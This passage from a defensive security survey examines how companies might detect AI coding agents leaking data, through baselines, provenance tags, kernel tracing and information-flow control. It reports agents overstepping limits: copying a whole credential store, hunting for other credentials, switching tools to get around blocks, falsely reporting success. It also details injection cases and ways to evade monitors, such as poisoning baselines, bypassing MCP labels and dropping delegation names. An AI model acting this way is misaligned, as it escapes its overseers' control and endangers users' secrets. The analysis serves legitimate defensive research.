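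| Each request, with one alert per session that contains a flagged request | 9.9 | 9,070 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,010,000 requests |

Judging whole sessions makes the problem much easier, but only if the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions. The last row shows what happens if it still judges each request separately, with a 0.1% false alarm rate, and then groups the alerts by session. If errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 requests has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999^200) of raising at least one false alarm. The company gets fewer alerts, but almost the same share of them are false. Grouping would probably help somewhat more in practice, because an unusual task produces many unusual requests, so errors tend to cluster.

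Using sessions also has drawbacks. An analyst who opens an alert has 200 requests to read instead of one, and a detector that waits for the session to end can report a leak only after it has happened. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes checking an agent's run at intervals so that a monitor can interrupt it. This could stop a leak earlier, but each check is another chance for a false alarm.

### False alarms in a simulated company

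The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the example is about what a good baseline achieves on other kinds of activity. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested baselines in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 people, 23 services and 415,040 events a day. The simulation included no AI agents. The baselines learned what was normal for each person, device and service, and flagged combinations they had never recorded and volumes far from the mean.

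The baselines found 56% of the attacks and raised 317 false alarms a day, about one per 1,300 events. Canale then counted only the highest-scoring alerts, up to a limit of ten false alarms a day, as a small security team might. Within that limit, the baselines found 7% of the attacks. Attacks were also far more common than in most companies, at roughly 36 a day, which should have made a larger share of the alerts correct.

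Combining weak signals worked much better. Each alert about a person, device or service, whether from a baseline or a fixed rule, raised that entity's risk *r* according to

*r* ← 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the weight of the alert. Two alerts of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The important step was to give little weight to alerts from rules that fire often. With a strong discount for frequent rules, the system found 49% of attacks within ten false alarms a day, and with a weaker discount only 10%. Linking related people, devices and services and tuning the rules raised this to 71%.

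This suggests that agent baselines could reasonably serve as one weak signal among several. A system that added up such signals would assign a higher risk to an agent that read an unfamiliar credential file, contacted a new site and worked at an odd hour, even if each event was minor. But the system would have little to add up in case B.

Baselines work well for regular activity. In Canale's simulation, baselines that did not account for the hour of day raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 spikes in data replication. Separate baselines for each hour helped find 29 of 39 large data thefts without adding false alarms, though Canale designed this fix after noticing the gap.

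Other results are less encouraging. When Canale multiplied the number of people and the traffic by ten, one combined system's detection rate on the same alert budget fell from 62% to 32%, because ten times as many harmless events could now trigger alerts. The best system found 97% of attacks of the older types, but 30% of attacks of types added after the rules were tuned. Canale also used real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include testers acting as intruders. On these records, the baselines reported new pairings of user and machine 32,000 times a day, and the combined systems found the testers within the alert budget only once.

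### How predictable agents are

A baseline works well only if the agent's behaviour is repetitive. Many agents have narrow jobs. An agent that processes invoices, for instance, may use the same few tools in the same order thousands of times. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the stable steps in an agent's work and checks new runs against them. Its test cases include agents that sort patients at a clinic and handle purchase requests. According to Zavrak, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, above 0.94. That is a strong result, but it was measured on the project's own benchmark and relied on templates that someone had to label for each scenario.

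Bühler and colleagues provide better evidence on how much agents vary. They ran Codex three times on each of 77 tasks and compared the commands, files and hosts it used. Their similarity score is 1 if two runs use the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. With one OpenAI model, three runs of the same task scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.30 when one or two of the runs came from a different task. Across three models, same-task sets scored higher than mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons.

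An agent with one job therefore leaves a recognisable but loose pattern. A coding agent that fixes a build in the morning and analyses data in the afternoon leaves a much weaker one. The 0.30 figure probably exaggerates how much a typical developer's tasks differ, because it comes from pairing each task with the most dissimilar one available. But even repeated tasks reached only 0.60, which leaves plenty of room for unexpected but harmless activity.

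Exabeam's white paper cites this variability as a reason to use baselines, arguing that fixed rules can't keep up with agents because two runs of the same workflow may produce completely different sequences of actions. If normal runs vary that much, baselines are less effective too, because a detector has to accept a wider range of behaviour and a harmful run can more easily fall within that range.

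Choosing a comparison group is similarly difficult. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, an article for the SIEM vendor Splunk, Sharad warns that judging agents by human standards could produce too many false alarms, because agents work so fast, while judging them as ordinary automation could lead a team to miss real anomalies.

### Drift and contaminated baselines

Even a predictable agent's behaviour changes when its provider releases a new model, its owner connects a new tool, or the developer starts a project in another programming language. The old baseline then no longer matches the agent's behaviour. This is called drift, and a detector that doesn't account for it will raise alerts about these changes.

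Sharif's remedy is to record every deployment change as a signed event. A sudden shift in behaviour after a recorded update is probably due to the update, while a sudden shift with no recorded update raises an alert. This is sensible for software that the company installs itself, but a provider can change a hosted model without the company deploying anything.

Relearning the baseline after each change takes time. Exabeam usually needs about 14 days of activity before a baseline is mature, and some of its rules need 7 or 28. Until then, the rules that depend on the baseline do not trigger. If a company replaced its agents' model every month and relearned the baseline each time, those rules would be inactive for almost half the year. Keeping the old baseline avoids this gap but causes more false alarms.

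Some agents never get a baseline. Exabeam acknowledges that an agent created for one task may finish within hours or days, before the system has enough data to build one. A coding agent that starts a temporary helper for each subtask would produce many such short-lived agents. A peer group can substitute for the missing history if the helpers do similar work, but the baseline for a mixed group would include a very wide range of behaviour.

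Misbehaviour during the learning period is a more serious problem, because the detector learns it as normal. Suppose a coding agent tends to post error messages to a public paste site when it gets stuck. If it does this several times in its first two weeks, the site becomes part of the baseline, and if the agent posts a password there in the third week, the detector raises no alert. This can happen without an attacker. Comparing the agent with a peer group may not help either, because the company's other coding agents probably run on the same model and may do the same thing.

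An attacker can also contaminate a baseline deliberately. Axelsson noted in 2000 that an intruder could gradually train a system to accept illegitimate activity. For example, an agent that normally uploads 40 MB a day could increase the amount by 1% daily. Each day would look similar to the one before, but after 90 days the agent would be uploading about 98 MB a day. Sharif's 90-day window is meant to expose such slow changes by comparing recent behaviour with a longer history. It works against growth in volume but not against a single small theft, which does not require changing the baseline.

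A security team could first remove the harmful sessions from the learning data, but it would need another way to recognise them, which is the problem anomaly detection was supposed to solve. Sharif acknowledges a related limit in the draft, whose method cannot detect an agent that behaves harmfully but always within its baseline.

### What Exabeam, Securonix and Splunk model

Several SIEM vendors now sell baselines for agents as an extension of user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which profiles employees and machines. Securonix calls its version Agent and Entity Behavior Analytics (AEBA), an abbreviation also used in Sharif's unrelated draft. Hunt's *AEBA* describes the Securonix version as a way to notice when an agent does something that its permissions allow but that is unusual given its history. The table summarises the companies' own descriptions.

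| Vendor | What it profiles | Main signals | Limits it acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exabeam | People who use chatbots, credentials that agents use, and agents with their own accounts | Request volume, token use, first use of a tool, order of tool calls, blocked or unsafe prompts | Short-lived agents, agents with several credentials, models that run on company machines |
| Securonix | Agents alongside users and other machines | Data volume, unfamiliar repositories, rarely used tools, working hours | A departure may be a legitimate change |
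| Splunk | Agents as a new type of entity | Tool use, resources accessed, frequency and order of actions | No single signal proves malicious intent |

These features are plausible, and a company with narrow, well-identified agents could get some value from them. Exabeam recommends giving such agents their own accounts, so that its existing rules apply to them as they do to employees. Coding agents are harder to monitor. The white paper puts Claude Code in a middle category where activity is spread across several credentials and visibility is "fragmented". Exabeam was still developing the software that would record such an agent's prompts, tool calls and credentials together.

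Exabeam also emphasises sequences of actions. *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise* (Willbanks, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that normally summarises code and then opens new repositories, calls new interfaces and sends messages outside the company. Each action could be legitimate, but the combination is more suspicious than any one of them. However, a developer who moves to a new project might cause the same sequence.

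These companies offer little evidence of how well their agent analytics perform. None of their descriptions gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Chelmo (2026) states in *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics* that the product reduces noise, but not by how much. Exabeam's white paper describes three attacks and lists the alerts they would raise, which explains the design but doesn't test it. One of the three, a hijacked code-review agent built on Claude Code, is labelled "Future-State" because it depends on features that didn't exist yet.

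Sharad describes a training session in which participants build baselines from agent records and Splunk's software catches a simulated attack. This shows that the software can detect an attack chosen for the class. Splunk would give a better idea of how the software performs in daily use if it reported how many alerts the same baselines raised in a month of normal agent work. A buyer could run that test without simulating an attack, by turning the product on and counting the alerts.

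### Tests on agent traces

Academic researchers do publish rates, but few have tested baselines on agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, nine of which are mainly about detecting anomalous runs. Only two of the nine turned runs into measurable signals and learned from earlier runs what counts as normal. A third looked for repetitive loops, and the other six relied mainly on language models to judge a run in the context of its task or of safety requirements.

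In Zavrak's study of tool calls, one of the more careful tests, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.975, caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of benign ones. It learned from labelled attacks as well as normal sessions, so it is not a pure baseline. Training a detector on benign sessions first and then on the labels gave no reliable advantage. With only tool names, response lengths and similar metadata, the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

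The same study found an evaluation flaw that could affect other published scores. Dividing sessions into training and test data at random puts sessions of the same task in both, so the detector can learn to recognise tasks instead of attacks. For the metadata detector, a random division raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.90. Results also depended heavily on the data. On ATBench, a collection of short sessions involving 2,084 tools, the best AUROC was 0.784, and the simpler detectors wrongly flagged 21% to 31% of safe sessions. Zavrak cites another study in which a detector trained on 35,000 synthetic traces wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data.

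Two other papers tested related detectors. *StepShield* (2026) had a language model judge whether an agent had gone rogue. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) trained a small classifier to find runs in which an agent wrongly reported success. When set to flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of these cases, but half its flags were false. This implies that it flagged about 5.4% of the runs without this error.

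The table shows how each detector would perform if it kept the same rates in a company where one session in 5,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example. This assumption favours the classifier for false success, which was not designed to find leaks.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are true in the test | Share if 1 session in 5,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
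| Zavrak's best detector | 92.7% | 7.1% | About 99% | 0.26% |
| *StepShield*'s language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 0.34% |
| *From Confident Closing*'s classifier | 72% | About 5.4% | 50% | 0.27% |

The detectors' results differ widely in their own tests but are almost the same in the last column. Most of the difference in the tests comes from how common attacks or rogue runs were in the data. Attacked sessions outnumbered benign ones six to one in Zavrak's data, while 8.1% of the runs in *StepShield* were rogue.

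*StepShield* describes its 8.1% as a realistic base rate, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a similar rate of 8% for unethical behaviour by models. This seems much too high for exfiltration by approved agents, because a company would probably notice without a detector if one run in twelve leaked data. Only about 0.02% of Intezer's AI-related alerts were real attacks, even though all of them came from activity that had already triggered some security rule. Even at 8%, *PreAct-Bench* found no model that met its lenient standard for predicting misconduct, which required catching at least three quarters of cases with at least 70% of warnings correct.

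Rules that forbid specific actions may work better than baselines where a company can write them. Bühler and colleagues also tested rules of this kind, such as ones against opening a private key or contacting a host outside the task's approved list. The rules caught four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Drift affects them less because they don't depend on what is normal for the agent. However, someone has to keep the list of approved hosts up to date, and like any allow-list, it would let case B through.

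A detector that raises no false alarms in 50 harmless runs could also have a false-alarm rate of up to about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. In the company with 50,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce about 2,900 false alarms a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 5,000, a researcher would need about 15,000 harmless runs with no false alarms, whereas Zavrak's main collection has 605 benign sessions.

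## Marking requests with the identity of the agent

Baselines and rules both work better if the logs show whether the agent or its user took an action, but on a laptop they usually don't. Suspicious activity that the user knew nothing about used to suggest that an intruder had taken over the machine. Now, as Fishbein points out, an analyst first has to work out whether an agent did it.

A *provenance tag* is a record attached to a request or to data that identifies the agent, user, task or source it came from. The simplest kind identifies who acted. A company can get this information by reading the process tree, isolating the agent, giving it its own account, or marking each request it sends. Reading the process tree requires no changes to the laptop, while marking requests requires the services that receive them to cooperate.

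### Process trees and Defender's map

EDR already records the process tree, which is often enough to identify the agent. In one of Fishbein's cases, a rule flagged PowerShell for possibly creating a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the machine. The tree showed that OpenAI's Codex had started PowerShell, which had started Python. The commands only looked for a free port on the laptop and ran a script from the developer's project.

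The tree may not show that an agent started something if it did so indirectly. In the Sophos case, if Cursor had managed to put its script in the startup folder, Windows would have run the script, and Cursor would not have been among the script's ancestors. Commands that an agent runs in an editor's built-in terminal may also share a branch with commands the developer typed. The tree also stays on the host, so a build server or cloud service doesn't receive it with a request.

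Microsoft Defender goes further by linking agents to accounts. Its exposure map, which Shteinberg describes, connects each agent it discovers to the device, the identity associated with that device, the agent's MCP servers, and the cloud resources that the identity can reach. Analysts can search these records alongside process, network and cloud logs, and can turn a search into an alert, such as one for a new agent with risky settings on a device tied to a privileged account.

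The map shows what an agent could reach but not what it did. If Amazon's log showed that the account in Shteinberg's example had used its encryption key, the analyst could see from the map that the ChatGPT desktop agent might have been responsible, but the user might have been responsible too.

### Containers and virtual machines

Isolating an agent, as Fishbein recommends, also helps identify its traffic. If the agent runs in a virtual machine with its own network address, the firewall can attribute every connection from that address to the agent, including connections made by programs the agent started, such as curl. This method works without the agent's cooperation.

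Traffic from containers and virtual machines often leaves the laptop with the host's address by default, so the company has to give the agent's environment a separate address or send its traffic through a separate proxy. Even then, the address is useful only inside the company's network, because outside services usually receive the company's public address. The address also identifies the environment rather than the program, so if the developer opens a shell in the agent's container, the firewall will attribute traffic from the developer's commands to the agent.

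### Separate accounts

If an agent has its own account, the logs show its actions under that account's name instead of the user's. In October, Microsoft (2025) announced Windows agent accounts for agents that act on the user's behalf. These are standard accounts, separate from the user's. The agent works in a separate session which, according to Windows Latest (2025), has its own desktop, process tree and permissions. In November, Microsoft (2025) added that a trusted source must sign each agent, and that Windows can block an agent by revoking its signature. Microsoft says administrators can track what the agents do using their existing account and event-log tools.

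The feature is off by default, and in April 2026 Microsoft's documentation still described it as a preview. A coding agent that a developer starts from an ordinary terminal still runs under the developer's account.

A separate account also reduces inherited trust, because the agent starts with few permissions and someone has to grant the rest. But an agent that repairs a build needs the project's files and probably a cloud password. If the developer gives it their own password, the cloud provider's log will attribute the agent's actions to the developer, even though the laptop's log identifies the agent. To distinguish the two in every log, the company has to create an account for the agent at each service it uses.

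### Three ways to mark a request

A request can also carry the agent's identity. A *delegated token* is a credential that names both the user and the agent. A *cloud condition key* is a label on a request that a cloud provider's access rules can test. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has such labels for requests that come through its tools for agents. A *signed web request* carries a cryptographic signature that the recipient can check against a key published by the agent's operator. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on this method under the name Web Bot Auth.

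| Mark | Who issues it | Who checks it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated token | An authorisation server, such as the company's login system | The service that receives the token | A general standard exists, but extensions for agents are still drafts |
| AWS condition keys | MCP servers that AWS runs | The AWS service that receives the request | In use |
| Signed web request | The agent or its operator | The website, or a proxy in front of it | An IETF working-group draft since September, with several public implementations |

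### Delegated tokens

OAuth is a widely used framework for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The program gets a token, which it sends with each request. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. In *impersonation*, the token names only the user, so the service cannot tell the agent from the user. In *delegation*, the token also names the agent, in a field called "act", short for actor.

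A delegated token for the failing build might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "aud": "https://build.example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent@example.com" }
}
```

The first line names the developer as the subject, "aud" names the service the token is for, and "act" names the agent. The agent gets and uses the token in four steps.

1. The agent sends the authorisation server one credential that represents the developer and another that represents the agent.
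2. The server validates both and decides whether this agent may act for this developer. The developer's credential can include a "may_act" field that names a permitted agent.
3. The server issues a token that names both.
4. The agent presents the token to the build server, which can apply rules to the pair. For instance, it might let the developer change the settings but let the developer's agent only read them.

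If the authorisation server signs the token, as is usual, the agent cannot remove its own name without invalidating the signature. But it can avoid being named by sending only the developer's credential in step 1. Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible without the agent's credential, so any token the server issues will let the agent impersonate the developer. A company can configure its server to refuse such requests from agents, but the standard leaves this to local policy.

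An ordinary token can also be copied, and it works for anyone who holds it until it expires. Short lifetimes help, and an example token in the standard lasts one minute. A stronger defence is to tie the token to a secret key, so that a thief needs the key as well.

The standard is weaker when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the coding agent asks a deployment agent to update the build server. The new token can name the deployment agent as the current actor and list the coding agent as an earlier one. But the build server must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so a rule against the coding agent would have no effect. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating this history across token exchanges, and they propose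 some.

According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), many companies instead take the shortcut of inferring the agent's identity from the client ID, which identifies the application registered with the authorisation server. This fails if several agents share one registration. McGuinness proposes that every token explicitly identify both the user and the agent, separately from the client ID.

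That draft was an individual proposal, set to expire on 1 November 2026. An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), proposed that an agent's token name both the agent and its user. It expired in February. A company can use the "act" field today among services it controls, but it can't assume that another company's services will interpret the field the same way.

### Cloud condition keys

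AWS runs MCP servers that let an agent call more than 15,000 AWS functions. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* describes two labels that these servers add to each request before passing it on. "aws:ViaAWSMCPService" is true if the request came through any of the servers, and "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP" contains the name of that server. In one of AWS's examples, an access rule lets an agent read files in cloud storage but stops it from deleting them, even if the developer has permission to delete them.

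The agent can't remove the labels, because AWS's server adds them after the request has left the laptop, but the agent can bypass the server. AWS's troubleshooting guide explains that the server uses the user's own credentials, which normally work for direct requests too. If the rule stops an agent from deleting a file through the MCP server, the agent could run AWS's command-line program instead, and AWS would treat the request as the developer's. This could happen without an attacker. In Sophos's data, Codex switched download tools in much the same way when security rules blocked it.

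A company can close this gap by giving the agent its own credentials and a rule that makes them work only through the MCP server. The rule has to cover requests with no label. AWS's reference page gives the value of "aws:ViaAWSMCPService" as false for a direct request, but also says the label is present only when an MCP server makes the request. A rule that blocks only requests labelled "false" might therefore let unlabelled ones through. To catch those, the rule can use AWS's version of the test that also matches when the label is missing.

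The labels identify which server a request came through, not which agent sent it, so Claude Code and Cursor get the same labels if they use the same server. AWS describes the automatic labels as a feature of the servers it manages, not those that customers install themselves.

Requests that an agent causes indirectly may lack the labels. For example, a cloud job started by an agent may make requests under its own role. According to AWS's documentation, a similar label, "aws:CalledVia", is absent in this situation. The MCP labels are probably absent too, because they depend on the server using the caller's credentials.

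### Signed web requests

Websites have their own reasons to identify agents, such as limiting bot traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the main Web Bot Auth draft, proposes a way for websites to identify agents without any prior arrangement with the agent's operator.

1. The operator creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures, and publishes the public key at a web address.
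2. The agent signs chosen parts of each request and includes the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the key from that address, checks the signature, and can store the key for later requests.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the parts of the request it covers. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised.

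Signing is voluntary, so an agent can omit the signature. Most web requests are unsigned, and the draft warns websites not to draw any conclusion from a missing signature.

A signature can also be copied. It needs to cover only the website's name and the address of the key, so anyone who observed a request signed this way could reuse the signature on the same website, for a different page or with different content, until it expired. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. An agent can limit the signature to one page by also signing the page address, but to cover the content it has to add a digest, a short fingerprint of the data. The draft doesn't require a digest, so a signed upload does not necessarily prove which file the agent sent.

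Patton (2025), an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, worried that the signatures might not be secure enough and asked for feedback on a way to tie each one to its encrypted connection. A signature copied to another connection would then fail. A genuine signature would probably also fail if it passed through a company's decrypting proxy, because the proxy opens a new connection to the website.

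The signature is also of limited use to an employer because it might not identify the company or developer the agent was working for. The draft envisages that the agent's provider owns the key, and advises against keys tied to individual people, so a website might learn only which provider's agent sent a request.

### The failing build on a fully tagged network

Suppose the company uses all of these methods. The coding agent runs in its own virtual machine, under its own account. All its traffic passes through a gateway, a proxy that logs the agent's identity and the developer's. The build server accepts delegated tokens, and the agent signs its web requests. The table shows the result for the three cases.

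| | A: build server, as asked | B: approved provider, stranger's account | C: public paste site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's log | The coding agent, for the developer, to the build server | The coding agent, for the developer, to the model provider | The coding agent, for the developer, to the paste site |
| Recipient's log | The developer and the agent, from the token | The stranger's account, from the key, and perhaps the agent's signature | A post, and perhaps the agent's signature |
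| Could a rule about agents stop it? | Yes, but the upload is legitimate | Not without cutting off the model | Yes, by blocking agents from paste sites |

In all three cases, an investigator no longer has to ask whether the developer ran the command. Tags help most in Case C, because the company can block paste sites for the agent alone instead of for the whole laptop, including the developer. It can also build a baseline from only the agent's activity.

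The tags help little in case B. The upload uses the stranger's key instead of the company's delegated token, and the gateway's log entry for it looks like those for the agent's other requests to the provider that day. An account-restriction header would stop the upload, but the tag identifies only the sender.

A tag can show that the agent made a request, but not whether it should have. Anthropic's log describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token. A tag would have correctly identified the agent, but it would have looked the same if the engineer had asked for the upload.

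A tag could even mislead when the misuse is deliberate. If a developer ordered the agent to commit a theft, an investigator who read too much into the agent's name might blame the software.

### How tags get lost

*Shared credentials* are probably the most common problem, because an agent on a laptop can often use the developer's. In one of Fishbein's cases, an AI code editor used the user's ngrok token to open a tunnel from the laptop to the public internet, so ngrok could reasonably attribute the tunnel to the user. In another, an agent that needed one token copied every password and key in the Mac's credential store to a temporary file. Any of those would have let it act under the user's name at another service.

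Overreach makes this worse. If an agent searches for other credentials after a login error, as one did in Anthropic's log, and finds one that works, its next request will carry the identity of that credential's owner. The tag will then be wrong in an incident that a security team would want to investigate.

*Child processes* may send requests without the mark that the agent's own code adds. If that code signs web requests but the agent uploads a file with curl, the upload will be unsigned unless someone has configured curl to sign it. Marks based on the virtual machine's address or the agent's account are more robust, because child processes normally run on the same machine and under the same account.

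Services can ignore a tag or fail to pass it on. A build server might accept a delegated token but log only the developer's name. If it then contacts a storage service with its own credential, the storage log will record the build server's identity. Raut's 2026 draft would address this by carrying the "act" field through a chain of internal services. With signed web requests, a proxy can break the signature by rewriting the page address, or remove the signature altogether. Meunier and Major ask proxies to leave signatures in place, but a website that receives an unsigned request can't tell whether a proxy removed the signature.

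### Adding marks at a gateway

Tags work only for cooperative software. Malware will not sign its requests, and an employee's home-made agent may not ask for a delegated token. This is a serious problem for finding unapproved agents, but it matters less for approved ones, even after prompt injection. The attacker influences which actions the model proposes, but the agent's ordinary code still carries them out and adds the tags, unless an action bypasses this code, such as by running curl.

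A gateway can handle that exception by adding the mark outside the agent's reach, as AWS's MCP servers do. This works only if the agent has no other route to the network and the gateway replaces any mark the agent supplies with its own. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could bypass the gateway or impersonate another agent.

To add a mark inside an encrypted web request, the gateway also has to decrypt it, which has drawbacks and risks. AWS avoids this because the agent connects directly to AWS's MCP server, which can read the request. A company could run similar servers for its internal services. For ordinary web traffic, it would still need a decrypting proxy, or it could settle for logging which agent opened each connection.

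The gateway must also recognise the agent by something the agent cannot change. Running the agent in a virtual machine with its own address works if the agent cannot escape from the machine. Running it under the developer's account on the developer's laptop does not, because the agent's traffic and the developer's then reach the gateway from the same address. The gateway would have to rely on software on the laptop to tell them apart, and that software would again have to read the process tree.

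## Tracing instructions and data to their source

An identity tag can show that the coding agent uploaded a password file, but not why. Another kind of provenance tag records what led to an action and where the data involved came from. The failing build shows why this tag must hold separate answers to three questions.

| | A: build server, as asked | B: approved provider, stranger's account | C: public paste site |
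|---|---|---|---|
| Which task led to the request? | Fix the build | Fix the build | Fix the build |
| Which text prompted it? | The developer's request | An instruction hidden in a package's documentation | No particular text; the agent decided to look for help |
| Which data does it carry? | The configuration file | The configuration file | The configuration file and error messages |

The task is the same in all three cases, so a log of tasks isn't enough to distinguish them. Case B is identifiable from the prompting text, which an outsider wrote. In case C, the warning sign is that secret data is going to a public site. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, stresses that harm can come from what influenced an action as well as from the action's content.

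### Joining the agent's log to the computer's records

An agent's log contains prompts, replies and tool calls, while the operating system records processes, files and connections. If the agent runs a script that writes a file, the log may show only that the script ran, and the system records may show only that a shell wrote the file.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, joined the two on Linux without changing the agent. They used eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. One program reads the agent's messages to its model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption, so no proxy has to decrypt the traffic. Another records program starts, file openings and connections. AgentSight links a reply to a system event using three clues:

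- *Process*: the event came from the agent or from a program it started.
- *Time*: the event followed the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- *Text*: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

A second language model then reads the joined record and looks for actions that don't fit the task.

AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average across three programming tasks. In one staged attack, a project's README file sent the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to upload /etc/passwd, the computer's list of user accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the upload as inconsistent with building the project. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one attack, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

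The three clues fail when the harm comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a job to open a remote-control connection an hour later. The system's scheduler starts the job, so it falls outside both the agent's process tree and the time window. AgentLoupe instead gives each new prompt a number and keeps it in the kernel. A program passes the number to any program it starts and any file it writes, and any program that later opens the file picks it up. In the test, AgentLoupe traced the delayed connection to the original prompt. It also linked two separate sessions, one of which had left a malicious instruction in a project file for the other to follow.

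This approach could help with cases like the script that Cursor tried to put in the Windows startup folder, although AgentLoupe runs on Linux. AgentLoupe made tasks take 4.5% to 8.0% longer. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks processes and files in a similar way, reports a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5% and recovered a chain of events that was missing from the agent's own trace.

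In case B, a joined record would contain the planted instruction, the model's decision to upload the file and the upload itself. An investigator could use the record to explain the leak, but the stranger would already have the password. Preventing the leak requires a check before the file is uploaded.

### How AEGIS judges an action

AEGIS, the monitoring system for supercomputers, checks whether an action fits the agent's task. Before the agent starts, its user provides a profile of what the task requires by writing one, choosing a template, or having a language model infer it from a description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

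Each machine records the agent's activity through eBPF and sends a signed summary to a central verifier, by default once a second. The verifier applies these tests:

- For a *read*, the file must be in a permitted location, and the total volume must be within the limit.
- For a *write*, the location must also not be read-only. If another agent soon reads the same file, the verifier raises an alert about a possible hidden channel.
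- For a *connection*, the destination must be on the task's list, and the agent must not have used up its allowance for outgoing data.

Besides slowing or stopping an agent that breaks these rules, AEGIS can cut off its access to shared files.

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12 runs. The median delay was about half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval. By then the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is enough for a password. On recordings of the same attacks, the researchers' versions of DLP, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four kinds, and analytics applied to one agent at a time caught none. AEGIS raised no alarms on 42 harmless actions, but that is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

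The attacks in these tests broke the profile, for example by opening a forbidden file or contacting an unlisted destination. In case B, the agent needs both the file it opens and the provider it contacts, so AEGIS would probably find no violation unless its optional filter for known injection phrases matched the planted text. In case C, it would detect the paste site, but perhaps only after the password had been sent.

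### Information-flow control

*Information-flow control*, an idea from the 1970s, deals with the other two questions, about text and data. It labels information and passes the labels on to whatever a program derives from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents in a system called FIDES, which works in three steps.

1. Each input gets two labels. One says whether its source is trusted, and the other lists who may read it.
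2. Anything derived from several inputs gets the strictest combination of their labels. If *x* comes from *a* and *b*, then

   readers(*x*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*),

   and *x* is trusted only if both *a* and *b* are. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Di another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both.
3. Before each tool call, a rule checks the labels. An *instruction rule* allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. A *data rule* allows *x* to go to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*x*).

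Data keeps its label through changes of form that would hide it from many DLP rules. An encoded copy, half of a card number and a one-sentence summary all inherit the original's label.

With these rules alone, an agent that read one outside email could no longer take any important action. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variable names. If the task depends on the content, a separate model with no tools reads it and can return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A planted instruction might make that answer wrong, but it can't directly control which tool the planning model uses.

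CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model uses only the user's request to write the whole plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from outside content. An interpreter runs the program, tracks each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call.

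### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none succeeded with the rules in force. But even without attacks, FIDES completed far fewer tasks, averaging 50% across the four environments compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. Applying the rules without FIDES's variables, which hide untrusted text, reduced the average to 42%, so the variables recovered some of the loss. FIDES completed more tasks with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

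Reports on CaMeL consistently show that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks, but they differ on how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which averaged results over three models, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 27% to zero but cut completed tasks from 72% to 41%. *ATrust* (2026) measured a similar drop in completed tasks of 34 percentage points.

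The results are worse on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Nearly all defences with near-perfect scores elsewhere struggled on it, and CaMeL completed none of the tasks in the *EvoSafeHarness* tests. CaMeL probably failed partly because it fixes its program before the task begins, whereas these tasks require an agent to respond to what it finds. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL also needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks.

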